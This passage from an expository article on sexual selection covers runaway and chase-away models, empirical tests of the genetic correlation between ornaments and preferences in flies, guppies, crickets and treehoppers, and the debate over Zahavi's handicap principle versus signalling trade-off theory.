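In the example's cycle, tails spend as much time too short as too long. However, Tazzyman, Iwasa and Pomiankowski (2013), in *Signaling Efficacy Drives the Evolution of Larger Sexual Ornaments by Sexual Selection*, reviewed experiments on mate choice and found that small sexual ornaments are very rare. Some ornaments, such as a patch of colour that would be absent without sexual selection, cannot be reduced, but many body parts could be. They attribute the rarity of small ornaments to large ones being more effective signals, a difference that the symmetrical model leaves out.

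### Differences from place to place

Day's own solution spreads the population over a range where the best tail length for survival varies. Migrants bring genes for tails suited to other places. Where the migrants' tails are too short, local selection keeps lengthening tails, and B pulls the preference upward as well. Day calls this migration bias because migration plays the same role here as biased mutation.

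Where newcomers' tails are too long, the same process makes females prefer short ones. Day proves that the average preference across the range is zero when each place is weighted by the square of its population density. The average departure of tails from their local survival optimum is also zero. The model therefore explains costly preferences that differ between regions much better than it explains a species whose males have overlong tails everywhere.

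In Day's simulations of a patchy habitat, preferences were strongest when movement between patches was moderate. With very little movement, tails match local conditions and selection has nothing to correct, while with a great deal, newcomers resemble residents.

Mate choice can bring males closer to their survival optimum by counteracting the effect of newcomers. When being choosy barely reduces females' fitness, however, mate choice exaggerates differences between regions. For one set of Day's values, it multiplies them by Gc/(Gc − ½aB) = 4. With a barrier to movement in the middle of the range, females on the side with shorter-tailed males came to prefer long tails, and those on the other side came to prefer short ones.

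### Preferences that respond to the males nearby

A female's experience can also change her preference. *Runaway Sexual Selection Without Genetic Correlations* (Bailey and Moore, 2012) adds a coefficient, Ψ, for how much the ornaments of the males she meets raise or lower her preference. If Ψ is positive, females that grow up among long-tailed males develop a stronger preference for long tails. Tails and preferences can then increase together even if B is zero, because each generation of females responds to the longer tails around it.

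The condition for a runaway becomes

B/G + Ψ > slope of the line of equilibria

In the earlier example with relative preferences, the slope was 0.5. A B/G of 0.2 would not be enough by itself, but adding a Ψ of 0.4 would take the total past the threshold. Ψ can also start the process. If longer tails help survival at first, they spread, and the preference rises with them before any genetic association has formed.

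Bailey and Moore also examined a version of their model with costs of choice and biased mutation. Ψ, the effect of social experience on preference, did not change the equilibrium, but a positive value made runaways more likely and widened the resulting cycles. Social experience therefore cannot by itself maintain a costly preference at equilibrium.

One well-studied case is the field cricket *Teleogryllus oceanicus*, in which a mutation has silenced the males in some populations. Females there hear fewer songs, and the songs they have heard affect how they choose mates. Estimates of this effect, Ψ, range from about −0.6 to 0.4 across populations. Negative values make a runaway harder, so flexible preferences can either hinder or promote one.

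### Tastes that come before the ornament

The collapse to zero depends on the assumption that mating at random reduces a female's fitness the least. If her senses already incline her toward some stimulus, suppressing that inclination may reduce her fitness. If the reduction is smallest at a preference of y₀, the resting point in Day's equations moves to y = y₀ and z = θ + ay₀/2c, so an ornament that lowers male survival can persist without biased mutation or migration.

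In sensory bias, a preference evolves for another purpose, such as finding food, and males later evolve a trait that appeals to it. Welsh and colleagues (2025) class it as a receiver-first mechanism, because the preference precedes the signal. But a hidden preference need not have had an earlier use. In simulations by Henshaw and colleagues, preferences for ornaments that no male yet had became strong through drift alone.

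Ryan's *Darwin, sexual selection, and the brain* reviews a well-known example, the túngara frog. The male's call is a whine to which he may add up to seven short chucks. Chucks make the call five times as attractive to females, but they also attract a frog-eating bat. They stimulate a part of the inner ear that the whine does not. Close relatives have ears with much the same tuning, although all but one lack chucks, so the tuning probably evolved before the chucks did. Similarly, female platyfish preferred males to which researchers had attached artificial tail swords, although male platyfish normally have none.

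Sensory bias explains how a preference starts better than it explains a long escalation. If other uses of the sense keep the preference from changing, the ornament grows only until its disadvantages offset the gain in matings. But once females choose by the ornament, genes for the preference and the ornament can become associated, and Fisher's process can begin. Henshaw and colleagues found that conspicuous ornaments evolved more often than less conspicuous ones, both when they reflected quality and when they were arbitrary.

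### Displays that harm the chooser

A display that exploits a female's bias may lead her to mate too often or with the wrong male. Brett Holland and William Rice proposed in 1998 that females then evolve resistance and males evolve stronger displays to overcome it, a process they called chase-away selection. It is a form of sexual conflict, in which a trait that benefits one sex lowers the fitness of the other.

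Ornaments grow under chase-away selection as they do in a runaway, but Sakaluk, Avery and Weddle (2006), in *Cryptic Sexual Conflict in Gift-Giving Insects*, identify two predictions that set chase-away apart. Females become less attracted to the display over time, and their attraction to it reduces their fitness. Resistance can look like choosiness, because a female who needs more stimulation accepts only the males with the strongest displays. Researchers can tell the two apart by comparing her response to a given display with that of females whose ancestors never encountered it.

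Sakaluk and colleagues did this with crickets. A male decorated cricket gives his mate a blob of jelly, which she eats while his sperm enters her. Sakaluk's team fed the same jelly to female house crickets, whose males offer no such gift, and controlled how long the sperm capsule stayed attached so that the amount of sperm could not explain the result. House crickets that ate the jelly took longer to mate again, while decorated crickets mated again equally soon with or without it. The jelly therefore seems to contain something that suppresses mating and that decorated crickets have evolved to resist. This supports the first prediction, but the experiment did not measure lost offspring or show that males had responded with stronger gifts.

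Whether resistance leads to an arms race depends on how females can resist. Rowe, Cameron and Day (2005), in *Escalation, Retreat, and Female Indifference as Alternative Outcomes of Sexually Antagonistic Coevolution*, write the chance that a female mates at an encounter as

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−S(P − T)))

where P is the strength of the male's display, T is the level at which she accepts half the time, and S is her sensitivity to differences in display. Suppose her best mating rate is 0.5. If T = 0 and S = 1, a display of P = 2 makes her accept 88 per cent of the time. Raising T to 2 brings her back to 0.5, but males with P = 4 then return her to 88 per cent. Sergey Gavrilets and colleagues had assumed in 2001 that only T could evolve, which makes such escalation likely.

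If the female's sensitivity to the display, S, can evolve too, she does better by becoming indifferent. At S = 0 she accepts half the time whatever the male does, so a stronger display no longer gains him anything. Rowe and colleagues found that females often evolve this indifference and lose little fitness. Arms races are more likely when females need the same sense for something else, such as finding food, and would be harmed by dulling it. Sensory bias relies on those same senses, so a display that exploits the search for food may be especially hard to escape.

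In the unstable conflict models that Mead and Arnold review, resistance and display eventually grow at a constant rate, whereas in Lande's runaway preference and display both accelerate.

### The models compared

Chooser fitness in this table means a female's own survival and number of young, leaving aside how attractive her sons are.

| Model | Preference over time | Ornament over time | Chooser fitness |
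|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice, below the runaway threshold | Moves to the line, then drifts along it | Same | Unchanged |
| Free choice, above the threshold | Accelerates | Accelerates | Unchanged |
| Costly choice, below the threshold | Declines to zero | Returns to the survival optimum | Recovers as choosiness disappears |
| Costly choice with biased mutation | Settles above zero | Stays exaggerated if choice is cheap enough | Slightly reduced |
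| Costly choice with a survival plateau | Can cycle | Can cycle between too large and too small | Reduced while preference is strong |
| Costly choice across a varied range | Positive in some places, negative in others | Too large in some places, too small in others | Reduced where preference is strong |
| Positive response to males nearby | Rises with the ornament; runaway is easier | Runaway is easier | Depends on the cost of choice |
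| Sensory bias alone | Exists before the ornament and stays the same | Grows until its costs match its benefits | Unchanged |
| Chase-away, only the threshold T evolves | Attraction to a given display weakens | Escalates | Reduced |
| Chase-away, sensitivity S also evolves | Often fades to indifference | Stops growing or shrinks | Little reduced |

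## Evidence for runaway in living animals

Fisher's process depends on heritable attractiveness in males, heritable preferences in females and a positive genetic correlation between the two, all of which biologists can measure. They have found heritable ornaments and heritable preferences in many species, so most of the debate is about the correlation. Hosken and Wilson, in *The problem of measuring trait-preference correlations without disrupting them*, write that without it, biologists would arguably have to rethink sexual selection completely.

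### Breeding for the ornament

A breeder can look for the correlation without knowing any of the genes, by breeding from only the longest-tailed males and not selecting among the females. If B is positive, the females' preference should shift along with tail length. It shifts by B/G for each unit of change in tail length, so a selection experiment can in principle measure the ratio on which a runaway depends.

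The best-known positive result comes from stalk-eyed flies, whose eyes sit at the ends of stalks that are much longer in males. In *Female choice response to artificial selection on an exaggerated male trait*, Wilkinson and Reillo (1994) selected males for long or short eye span, relative to body size, for 13 generations. Females from the long-span lines and from an unselected population preferred males with long eye spans. In the short-span lines, selection on males had reversed this preference, and females preferred males with short eye spans.

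Wilkinson and Reillo also watched the flies in the wild, where females gather at roosting sites each evening. Males with longer eye spans had more females around them. Females in groups with a male with a long eye span tended to be older than those in other groups and carried no fewer eggs, so there was no sign that choosing harmed their survival or fecundity. However, observations like these could easily miss a 1 per cent loss, which is enough to make a preference collapse in Day's model.

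Later work on the same flies makes the breeding result harder to interpret. Some males carry a "selfish" X chromosome that gets into more than its share of their working sperm, so they father mostly daughters. *Male eye span in stalk-eyed flies indicates genetic quality* (Wilkinson and Crymes, 1998) argues that a long eye span marks males that suppress this effect. *Correlated responses to long-term artificial sexual selection in stalk-eyed flies* (Wilkinson, Amitin and Johns) reports that after 22 generations of selection on eye span, the lines differed in the sex ratio of their broods because the selfish chromosome had changed in frequency. In *Genetic linkage between a sexually selected trait and X chromosome meiotic drive*, Johns and Wilkinson (2005) looked for the genes behind both traits in 1,228 second-generation offspring of crosses between lines with long and short eye spans. They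 note that males with long eye spans also win contests with other males. A female who prefers a long eye span may therefore gain more than attractive sons. This makes the flies poor evidence for an arbitrary ornament, though they are still good evidence for the correlation.

#### Mixed results in guppies

Female guppies generally prefer males with large orange spots. *Genetic segregation for male body coloration and female mate preference* (Sato and Kawata, 2020) lists three earlier experiments in which researchers bred males for more or less orange and then tested the females' preference. Houde (1994) and Brooks and Couldridge (1999) found that the preference had changed too, but Breden and Hornaday (1994) did not.

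Sato and Kawata's experiment cannot settle the question, because they selected males for orange and females for their response to it at the same time. It does show that the two traits can respond differently to selection. After three generations, the orange area had more than doubled in the high line and fallen by 16 per cent in the low line. The females' response to orange had fallen by 25 per cent in the low line, but it had also fallen by 5 per cent in the high line, even though only the most responsive females had bred there. Sato and Kawata suggest that the starting population had genes for a weaker response but none for a stronger one. The experiment had no control lines or replicates.

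In *Direct selection on male attractiveness and female preference*, Hall, Lindholm and Brooks (2004) scored male guppies' attractiveness by how females responded to them in choice trials. They scored females by how strongly each preferred the males that other females liked. One treatment bred from the most attractive males, another from the least attractive males, and a third from the females with the strongest preference. A fourth had no selection, and they ran each treatment twice.

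After three generations, neither attractiveness nor preference had changed significantly. Based on earlier estimates of heritability, the team had expected attractiveness to shift by 0.34 to 0.58 standard deviations. The actual changes were less than a tenth as large and inconsistent in direction.

The lack of response in female preference is easy to explain, because earlier work on the same population found no measurable heritability in the preference for attractive males. Fisher's process requires daughters to inherit their mothers' preferences. Attractiveness was heritable in the earlier work, so its failure to respond is more surprising. Male guppies can be attractive in at least three ways (large orange patches, iridescence or a large tail), so one possible explanation is that different lines moved toward different combinations.

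Differences in fecundity may also have counteracted the selection. Females had the most young in the lines bred from unattractive males and the fewest in the lines bred for strong preference. This result is tentative because there were only eight lines, but it suggests that genes for attractiveness and choosiness can lower female fecundity, an effect that Lande's model does not include.

### Comparing brothers with sisters

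Researchers can also estimate the correlation without artificial selection, by testing whether families with attractive sons have choosy daughters. In insects, they often use inbred lines instead of families because animals within a line are nearly identical genetically.

In 1,322 trials reported in *Genetic Variation and Covariation in Male Attractiveness and Female Mating Preferences*, Ratterman, Rosenthal and colleagues (2013) paired males and females from ten inbred lines of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* in every combination. They counted a male as attractive if females mated with him quickly, and a female as choosy if the time she took to mate varied a lot with the kind of male. Lines with attractive males had choosy females. This result concerns how strong females' preferences are, which Lande held constant, rather than which males they prefer. Females of different lines ranked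 the males differently.

Ingleby, Hunt and Hosken (2013), in *Genotype-by-Environment Interactions for Female Mate Choice of Male Cuticular Hydrocarbons*, studied a related fly, *Drosophila simulans*. Earlier work had found that attractive fathers in this species have attractive sons and that females neither gain nor lose directly by choosing, which makes it close to the animal in Lande's model. Ingleby and colleagues scored males by the waxy compounds on their bodies, which females use in choosing. The correlations between these scores and female preference were all positive, but none was significant. They measured preference by whether females accepted the males they met, which mixes preference for particular males with general willingness to mate.

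Treehoppers are small plant-feeding insects that court by sending vibrations through stems. Fowler-Finn, Kilmer and colleagues played females of two species 19 versions of the male signal, each at a different frequency, to find the one each female answered most (*Variation in signal–preference genetic correlations in Enchenopa treehoppers*, 2015). They then compared the females with their brothers. The brothers' signals were clearly heritable (0.50 and 0.40 in the two species), but the females' favourite frequency was less heritable (0.20 and 0.09).

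| Animal | Male trait | Female trait | Lines or families | Genetic correlation | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *D. melanogaster* | Overall attractiveness | Choosiness | 10 | 0.77 | about 0.28 to 0.94 |
| *D. simulans*, reared at 23 °C | Attractiveness of waxy compounds | Acceptance of males | 20 | 0.23 | −0.23 to 0.61 |
| *D. simulans*, reared at 25 °C | Same | Same | 20 | 0.38 | −0.07 to 0.71 |
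| Treehopper on hop tree | Signal frequency | Favourite frequency | 15 | −0.14 | −0.81 to 0.66 |
| Treehopper on viburnum | Same | Same | 13 | 0.35 | −0.72 to 0.70 |

The intervals are more informative than the estimates because they show that the treehopper data are compatible with no correlation, a positive correlation strong enough to matter a great deal, or a strongly negative one.

### Why reviewers disagree

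Greenfield, Alem and colleagues (2014), in *The dilemma of Fisherian sexual selection*, combined the published estimates. They found a significant positive correlation in fewer than 20 per cent of species, and the average correlation was only slightly above zero. No thorough study covering several subgroups of a species had found a significant positive correlation.

Fowler-Finn and Rodriguez (2016), in *The causes of variation in the presence of genetic covariance*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. More than 60 per cent of the studies they reviewed had detected a correlation. The share was about 90 per cent where the preference had moderate or high genetic variation, and zero where it had little or none. Fisher's theory predicts this pattern, but a correlation is also harder to detect when one of the two traits hardly varies. The gap between the two reviews may be partly because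 this one counted studies and the other counted species.

Both reviews had to rely on small studies. Sharma, Wilson and Hosken (2016), in *Fisher's sons' effect in sexual selection*, argue that low statistical power is almost certainly why studies keep failing to find the correlation. Suppose the true correlation is 0.2, around the upper end of what Roff and Fairbairn's simulations usually produced. Even if researchers measured each family without error, they would need about 195 families for an 80 per cent chance of a significant result. With 20 families, the chance would be roughly one in eight.

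The usual breeding design may also destroy part of the correlation. To separate genetic from environmental effects, researchers often assign females to males at random. But Fisher's correlation exists because females choose, and Hosken and Wilson point out that random pairing breaks it up. After g generations of random mating, the fraction that remains is

(1 − c)^g

where c is the rate at which the shuffling of chromosomes separates the two genes. For genes on different chromosomes, c is 0.5, so one generation would reduce a correlation of 0.2 to 0.1. Detecting that would take about 780 families. If the genes lie very close together, almost nothing is lost. Hosken and Wilson do not know which case is more typical, so they cannot say how far the published estimates are too low.

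They recommend letting the animals choose their own mates and working out the family relationships afterwards, or using lines that each descend from one wild-caught female. Ingleby's team used such lines, and Fowler-Finn's team collected treehopper mothers that had already mated in the wild. Random pairing is therefore a less likely explanation for their weak results, but both studies are far too small to rule out a correlation of 0.2.

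### Attractive sons or healthier offspring

A female can gain through her offspring in two ways by choosing her mate. Her sons may inherit their father's attractiveness, as Fisher proposed, or her sons and daughters may inherit "good genes" that help them to survive and reproduce. In *Meta-analysis suggests choosy females get sexy sons more than "good genes"*, Prokop, Michalczyk and colleagues (2012) compared the evidence for the two, using studies that related fathers' sexually selected traits to their offspring's attractiveness, life history, physiology, behaviour and body form. They found stronger evidence for attractive sons.

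Evidence that sons inherit attractiveness supports the first of Fisher's requirements, but it does not show that choosy females have more grandchildren. On Lande's line of equilibria, attractive sons mate more but die earlier, and the two effects on their number of offspring cancel out. Attractiveness can also be heritable because it reflects health, so the rival good-genes explanation predicts attractive sons too. The evidence for the other benefits is weaker, which counts against good genes, but those benefits could be real and too small for most studies to detect.

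Han, Robledo-Ruiz and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling mate choice evolution through indirect genetic effects*, measured attractiveness without deciding beforehand which traits make it up. They ran 826 mating trials with field crickets of known ancestry to estimate how much one cricket's genes affected its partner's behaviour. If related males tend to be mounted quickly, whichever females they meet, they share genes for being attractive, whether those genes act through song, smell or something else.

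By this measure, attractiveness was heritable in both sexes. Males from families that started singing sooner were also mounted sooner (genetic correlation 0.99). Genes for attractiveness in females were correlated with genes for larger testes in males (correlation 0.67, P = 0.04). A male that mates with an attractive female might therefore have attractive daughters and sons that do well in sperm competition. The evidence for this second correlation is weak, because the team tested many correlations without correcting for their number.

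The females' own genes had no detectable effect on how soon they mounted. This delay measures a female's readiness to mate more than her taste, so taste could still be inherited. But Han and colleagues did not calculate the correlation between attractiveness and preference, and their results establish only the male half of what runaway in male display requires.

### Should arbitrary choice be the null hypothesis?

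The ornithologist Richard Prum argued in 2010 that Fisher's process, as Lande and Kirkpatrick modelled it, should be the null model of mate choice, the explanation biologists accept until there is evidence that something more is needed. The argument is persuasive because the process assumes little. Fowler-Finn and colleagues list its requirements as genetic variation in the signal, genetic variation in the preference, and some initial reason for the two to be matched in mating. All three are common in nature. An honest signal also requires a dependable link between the ornament and its bearer's quality. On Prum's view, anyone who thinks that a peacock's train advertises health has to demonstrate that link, and cannot assume that every unexplained ornament signals some quality not yet identified.

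Critics reply that the null model makes a large assumption of its own, that choosing a mate does a female no direct harm. Her gain through attractive sons is probably small, and a slight direct loss could cancel it. Fowler-Finn and colleagues answer that few researchers have compared the two forces in the same species, and that some results suggest the gain can be larger than the loss. Still, if choosing does harm her, defenders of the null model have to add biased mutation, migration or something similar to keep the preference from disappearing, which reduces the model's advantage in simplicity over its rivals.

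Prum's proposal is also awkward to test, because biologists' statistical null hypothesis is that the correlation is zero, whereas Prum's null model predicts that it is positive. A study that finds a correlation is consistent with Prum's model, and a study too small to detect one doesn't count against it. Only a large study with a result close to zero would. Even then, Greenfield and colleagues suggest that mate choice might persist if the correlation appears only intermittently, which would make the model very hard to refute. Small studies also favour the null model because they will often miss a weak link between an ornament and health.

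Rodríguez, in *Back to the basics of mate choice*, proposes an explanation that requires neither a correlation nor a benefit from choosing one male over another. Females usually gain from a limited number of matings, while males can gain from many more. Selection therefore favours females that are willing to mate but do not accept every male. Mate choice arises as soon as males differ in their ability to win acceptance. When males become better at winning acceptance, females have to become more selective to keep their number of matings the same, so displays and preferences escalate together.

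A female could also limit her matings by accepting the first male she meets and then stopping. Rodríguez replies that where several males are present, even a rule such as "mate with the nearest" makes males compete to seem nearest, for instance by calling louder. In this account, ornaments become costly and, as a by-product, may come to reflect the condition of the males that bear them. Rodríguez thinks this explains why links between ornaments and quality vary so much and are weak on average. Weak selection for good genes could also explain this pattern, so the pattern does not distinguish between the two explanations.

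### Telling the explanations apart

A positive correlation between an ornament and the preference for it cannot show that the ornament is arbitrary, because mate choice produces this correlation whether or not the ornament reflects health. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to measure the offspring's survival and fecundity as well as the sons' mating success.

The correlation between ornament and preference need not come from mate choice, because one gene might affect both the ornament and the way females perceive it. Rick, Mehlis and Bakker (2011), in *Male Red Ornamentation Is Associated with Female Red Sensitivity in Sticklebacks*, found that redder fathers had daughters whose eyes were more sensitive to red. Mate choice could have brought separate genes for colour and vision together, or the two traits could share genes. In fruit flies, by contrast, Hosken and Wilson cite the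 gene *period*, which alters the male's song without altering the female's preference for it. Assigning mates at random for several generations could test for shared genes, because a correlation between unlinked genes should fade, while one caused by a shared gene should remain.

Neither test would show that a population is running away. To compare B/G with the slope of the line of equilibria, researchers would also have to measure how quickly survival and mating success fall as the ornament changes. Watching for acceleration would take a long time. At the rate in the earlier runaway example, the gap between the preference and the line would widen by only about 7 per cent over the 13 generations of the stalk-eyed fly experiment.

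## Handicaps and the conditions for honest signals

A female can judge a male's condition, meaning the resources he has for survival and display, from his ornament only if males in poor condition do not grow the same ornament as males in good condition. Males in poor condition would win more matings if they did, so something has to stop them. Biologists call a signal honest if its strength reliably tracks a quality that the receiver cares about. A male that displays more than his quality warrants is a cheat, whether or not he intends to deceive. The best-known explanation of honesty is that honest signals have to be costly.

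### Zahavi's handicap

In 1975 the Israeli biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed an alternative to Fisher's runaway. He thought that a peacock's long train made it harder to escape predators and move about, and that peahens preferred it for that reason. He called such an ornament a handicap and described it as "a kind of test". A male that survives with a long train has passed the test, and a longer train makes the test harder. A plain male may be just as strong, but a female can't tell.

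Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, trace how Zahavi later put more weight on waste. In a 1997 book, he and Avishag Zahavi wrote that "by wasting one proves conclusively that one has enough assets to waste". The economist Thorstein Veblen had argued much the same about the expensive clothes and jewellery of the rich. Zahavi applied the idea to all communication, even between the cells of one body. He also held that signals evolve by a special "signal selection" that favours waste, unlike ordinary selection, which favours efficiency.

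Richard Dawkins objected that by this logic selection should favour males with only one leg and one eye. John Maynard Smith raised the more technical objection that a choosy female's sons inherit the handicap as well as their father's quality. Suppose half of all males are strong and half are weak, and that a long tail reduces survival from 80 to 60 per cent among strong males and from 60 to 10 per cent among weak ones. The tail works as a test, because 86 per cent of long-tailed survivors are strong, compared with 57 per cent of those without long tails.

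Suppose, for simplicity, that offspring take entirely after their father, except that daughters never grow the tail. A female who picks a long-tailed survivor raises her daughters' survival from 71 to 77 per cent but lowers her sons' from 71 to 53 per cent. She benefits overall only if her sons' tails attract enough extra mates, in which case the advantage comes from Fisher's process. Three early models, one of them by Maynard Smith, likewise gave no support to Zahavi's test.

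The test also depends on how the tail affects survival. If it halved every male's chance of survival, 57 per cent of long-tailed survivors would be strong, the same share as among plain ones, so a female could not use the tail to judge a male's strength. Andrew Pomiankowski later showed that a handicap of this kind can spread when the effects of the handicap and of male quality on survival do not multiply, but only if the preference is already common enough.

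### Grafen's model

Zahavi had a second idea, which he published in 1977. Males might adjust their displays to their condition, and a male in good condition might pay less for a display of a given size. In 1990, Alan Grafen built a mathematical model on these two assumptions. In the example that Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025), in *A general signalling theory*, take from it, a male's fitness is

w = pʳqᵃ

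Here q is his quality, between 0 and 1, and a is the size of his display. The value of p rises with how favourably females respond to the display, and r sets how much their response matters to his mating success. His chance of surviving the display is qᵃ. Each extra unit of display multiplies that chance by q, so it reduces a weak male's chance by a larger proportion. A male of quality 0.7 keeps 70 per cent of his chance, while a male of quality 0.4 keeps 40 per cent.

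A male's best display is the one at which a slight increase would raise his mating success by the same percentage as it lowers his survival. Females do best when their response matches his true quality, so that p = q. Together, these conditions give

a = a₀ + r ln(ln q₀ / ln q)

where q₀ is the quality of the weakest males and a₀ is the size of their display. Let r be 1, let q₀ be 0.2, and suppose the weakest males do not display at all. A male of quality 0.4 should then display 0.56 units and a male of quality 0.7 should display 1.51. Each does worse by copying the other:

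| Quality | Display | Survival | Mating success | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.56 (honest) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 0.4 | 1.51 (exaggerated) | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| 0.7 | 1.51 (honest) | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| 0.7 | 0.56 (understated) | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Grafen concluded that Zahavi had been right and that honesty requires waste. Dawkins changed his mind after reading the manuscripts, Maynard Smith publicly apologised to Zahavi, and the handicap principle became the standard textbook explanation of honest signals. The economist Michael Spence had published a nearly identical model in the 1970s, in which a degree shows employers that an applicant is able because less able people find studying harder, even if the applicant learned nothing useful.

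Grafen's model did not answer Maynard Smith's objection. In a companion paper on the genetics, Grafen assumed that a male's surroundings determine his quality, and that females gain by having more young. The sons of choosy females therefore did not need inherited quality to make up for an inherited handicap. Penn and Számadó know of only one later study of the problem, by Georg Nöldeke and Larry Samuelson, who found an honest equilibrium only when females did not bear the cost of the males' displays.

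### A game with two kinds of male

A simpler game shows the role of cost. Each male is either strong or weak and chooses whether to signal. Females accept all males that signal and no others, and acceptance is worth 10 to either kind of male. A male therefore signals if the signal costs him less than 10.

| Cost to a strong male | Cost to a weak male | Strong male's net gain | Weak male's net gain | Who signals |
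|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 9 | −2 | Only strong males |
| 0 | 12 | 10 | −2 | Only strong males |
| −2 | 12 | 12 | −2 | Only strong males |
| 8 | 9 | 2 | 1 | Everyone |
| 11 | 12 | −1 | −2 | No one |

The signal is honest in the first three games. In the second it costs strong males nothing, and in the third it benefits them even if no female is watching. In the fourth game the signal costs every male a lot, but females learn nothing from it. A cost at equilibrium, when nobody can gain by changing behaviour, is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty. Honesty depends on the signal costing a strong male less than 10 and a weak male more than 10, so that weak males gain nothing by cheating.

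This makes honesty hard to study by measuring costs. In the first game, the signal stays honest because a weak male would bear a cost of 12 if he signaled. But only strong males signal, so a biologist would measure a cost of 1 and might conclude that nothing prevents cheating. To observe the cost of 12, the biologist would have to make a weak male signal.

Females in the fourth game might stop accepting every male that signals. Suppose a quarter of males are strong, and a female gains as much from a strong mate as she loses from a weak one. If females accept nine signallers in ten, a weak male who signals gains 9 on average from being accepted and loses 9 by producing the signal. If a third of the weak males signal, half of all signallers are strong, and a female does equally well by accepting or rejecting them. Neither sex can then gain by changing its behaviour. Számadó and colleagues call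 this a hybrid equilibrium. The signal is partly honest, since a signaller is twice as likely to be strong as a male picked at random.

Signals can also be honest when signalling harms weak males no more than strong ones, as long as signallers differ in how much they benefit. Charles Godfray showed this in a model of begging chicks. If begging lowers every chick's fitness by 5 units, and food raises a hungry chick's fitness by 10 and a well-fed chick's by 3, only hungry chicks should beg.

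Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, extended the result to displays and qualities that vary continuously. If a male's fitness is plotted against the size of his display, honesty requires the curve to peak at the display that matches his quality. The cost an honest male bears affects only the height of the peak, which does not matter for honesty, so the cost can be large, zero or negative. Grafen's equations also allow any of these costs, and he found that honest males bear a cost because he also assumed that the weakest males bear none. Penn and Számadó accept that this assumption may be realistic, but the signal's honesty does not depend on it.

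Számadó's team also ran such games with people in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (2022). They randomly assigned some players to be high-quality or low-quality signallers, who could ask a partner for a resource with a weak or a strong signal. Depending on the version, the strong signal cost high-quality players money, cost them nothing, or paid them a bonus. The team separately varied whether switching to the strong signal had no effect on payoffs, reduced them equally for both types, or reduced them more for low-quality players. When switching reduced payoffs more for low-quality players, players signalled honestly whether the strong signal cost high-quality players money, cost them nothing, or paid them a bonus. A high cost without that difference did not make them honest. The experiment shows that people respond to these incentives as the theory predicts, but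 it cannot show which incentives animals face, because the team set the payoffs.

### Trade-offs in place of handicaps

Penn and Számadó conclude that biologists should abandon the handicap principle. They regard Zahavi's reasoning as circular, since he explained costly signals by their honesty and honest signals by their cost. They also argue that "waste" is the wrong word for a display that brings a male more offspring than it loses him. In Grafen's model, males display because the gain in matings outweighs the loss in survival, as Darwin had supposed, and any male that displayed more than his optimum would leave fewer descendants. They therefore regard Grafen's model as a model of Zahavi's 1977 idea and an alternative to the handicap principle.

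Számadó and colleagues propose replacing the handicap principle with signalling trade-off theory. A larger display can raise a male's mating success but lower his survival. The display is an honest signal when this trade-off is more favourable for males in good condition, so that they do best with larger displays. If all males face the same trade-off, they all do best with the same display, which then carries no information about their condition.

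*The balance model of honest sexual signaling* (Fromhage and Henshaw, 2022) shows how such differences can arise when fitness is the product of mating success and survival. In a minimal version, a male divides his resources between display and survival, and his fitness is the two amounts multiplied together. A male with 10 units does best by spending 5 on each, for a fitness of 25. A male with 4 units does best by spending 2 on each, for a fitness of 4. If he spends 3 on display, his fitness falls to 3, and if he spends all 4, it falls to zero. Richer males display more, even though a unit of display uses the same amount of resources for every male. If fitness were the sum of the two amounts, every split would be equally good, and display would not have to reflect a male's resources.

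The trade-off theory also covers dishonest signals, which Zahavi largely ignored. A deceptive signal can be costly too, since a bird that pretends to have a broken wing to lure a predator from its nest takes a risk. In one species of cuttlefish, a male can court a female with one side of his body while showing female colours to a rival on the other. Számadó and colleagues predict more cheating when the difference in trade-offs disappears. A weak male about to die anyway has little to lose by signalling. If this cut his cost in the first game from 12 to 3, he would gain by signalling. Many studies, though not all, have found that animals put more into reproduction when their prospects of survival are poor.

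The best defence of the handicap principle is that many biologists already use the term for what Grafen's model describes. Jay Biernaskie, Grafen and a colleague wrote in 2014 that the fundamental point of costly signalling theory is the potential cost of faking a signal, and they explicitly included signals that cost honest animals very little. In 2025, Falk and colleagues used "handicap mechanisms" to mean differences in either costs or benefits. Zahavi himself wrote in 1977 that a handicap might work at very small cost, and in 1981 that a reliable signal costs a cheat more than an honest animal. On this reading, the critics have refuted a doctrine that few biologists hold, and their own theory restates what many biologists already mean by the handicap principle.

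This reply successfully defends how biologists use the word, but accepting it means giving up Zahavi's best-known claims, that signals must be wasteful and that they evolve because they are harmful. The choice of word has also affected research. Penn and Számadó point out that most tests of the principle measured how much energy a display uses, which reveals little about whether an animal would benefit from cheating.

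The critics overstate some of their evidence. Számadó and colleagues say Andersson's widowbird experiment contradicts the handicap principle because longer tails brought more matings. But Zahavi also expected females to prefer longer tails, and the experiment did not measure survival. The critics' own prediction, that every honest signal involves a trade-off that depends on condition, is also hard to refute. They say that infinitely many trade-offs could make a given signal honest and that the relevant one may be obscure, so a researcher who fails to find it can always suppose they missed it.

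### What the peacock's train costs

Zahavi's description of the peacock's train as a burden seemed too obvious to need testing, and for decades there was little evidence either way. Graham Askew filmed five peacocks taking off with their trains, which weigh about 300 grams, and again after he had clipped the feathers. *Peacock's train is not such a drag* (University of Leeds, 2014) reports no significant difference in the power the birds put into gaining speed and height over the first two wingbeats. In a wind tunnel the train doubled the drag, but overcoming drag takes only a tiny part of the power a peacock uses at take-off. With five birds, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, and it did not test stability in the air.

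Peacocks also walk efficiently. In *The peacock train does not handicap cursorial locomotor performance*, Thavarajah, Tickle and colleagues (2016) measured the oxygen use of peacocks walking on a treadmill at speeds from half a metre to one metre per second. They tested the birds in May, when their trains were full, and in November, when new ones had barely begun to grow. With full trains, the birds used less energy at every speed, about 12 per cent less at 0.75 metres per second according to the fitted curves, and their stride was the same. In *The metabolic cost of walking on an incline in the Peacock*, Wilkinson, Thavarajah and Codd (2015) found that peacocks walked uphill more efficiently than any bird previously tested in this way.

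The train is unlikely to make walking easier. Thavarajah and colleagues suggest that hormones build up the males' muscles in the breeding season, which could hide the effect of the extra weight. Clipping the same birds' trains within one season would separate the effect of the weight from that of the muscles. Both teams also tested the birds only at walking speeds, whereas a peacock fleeing a leopard runs.

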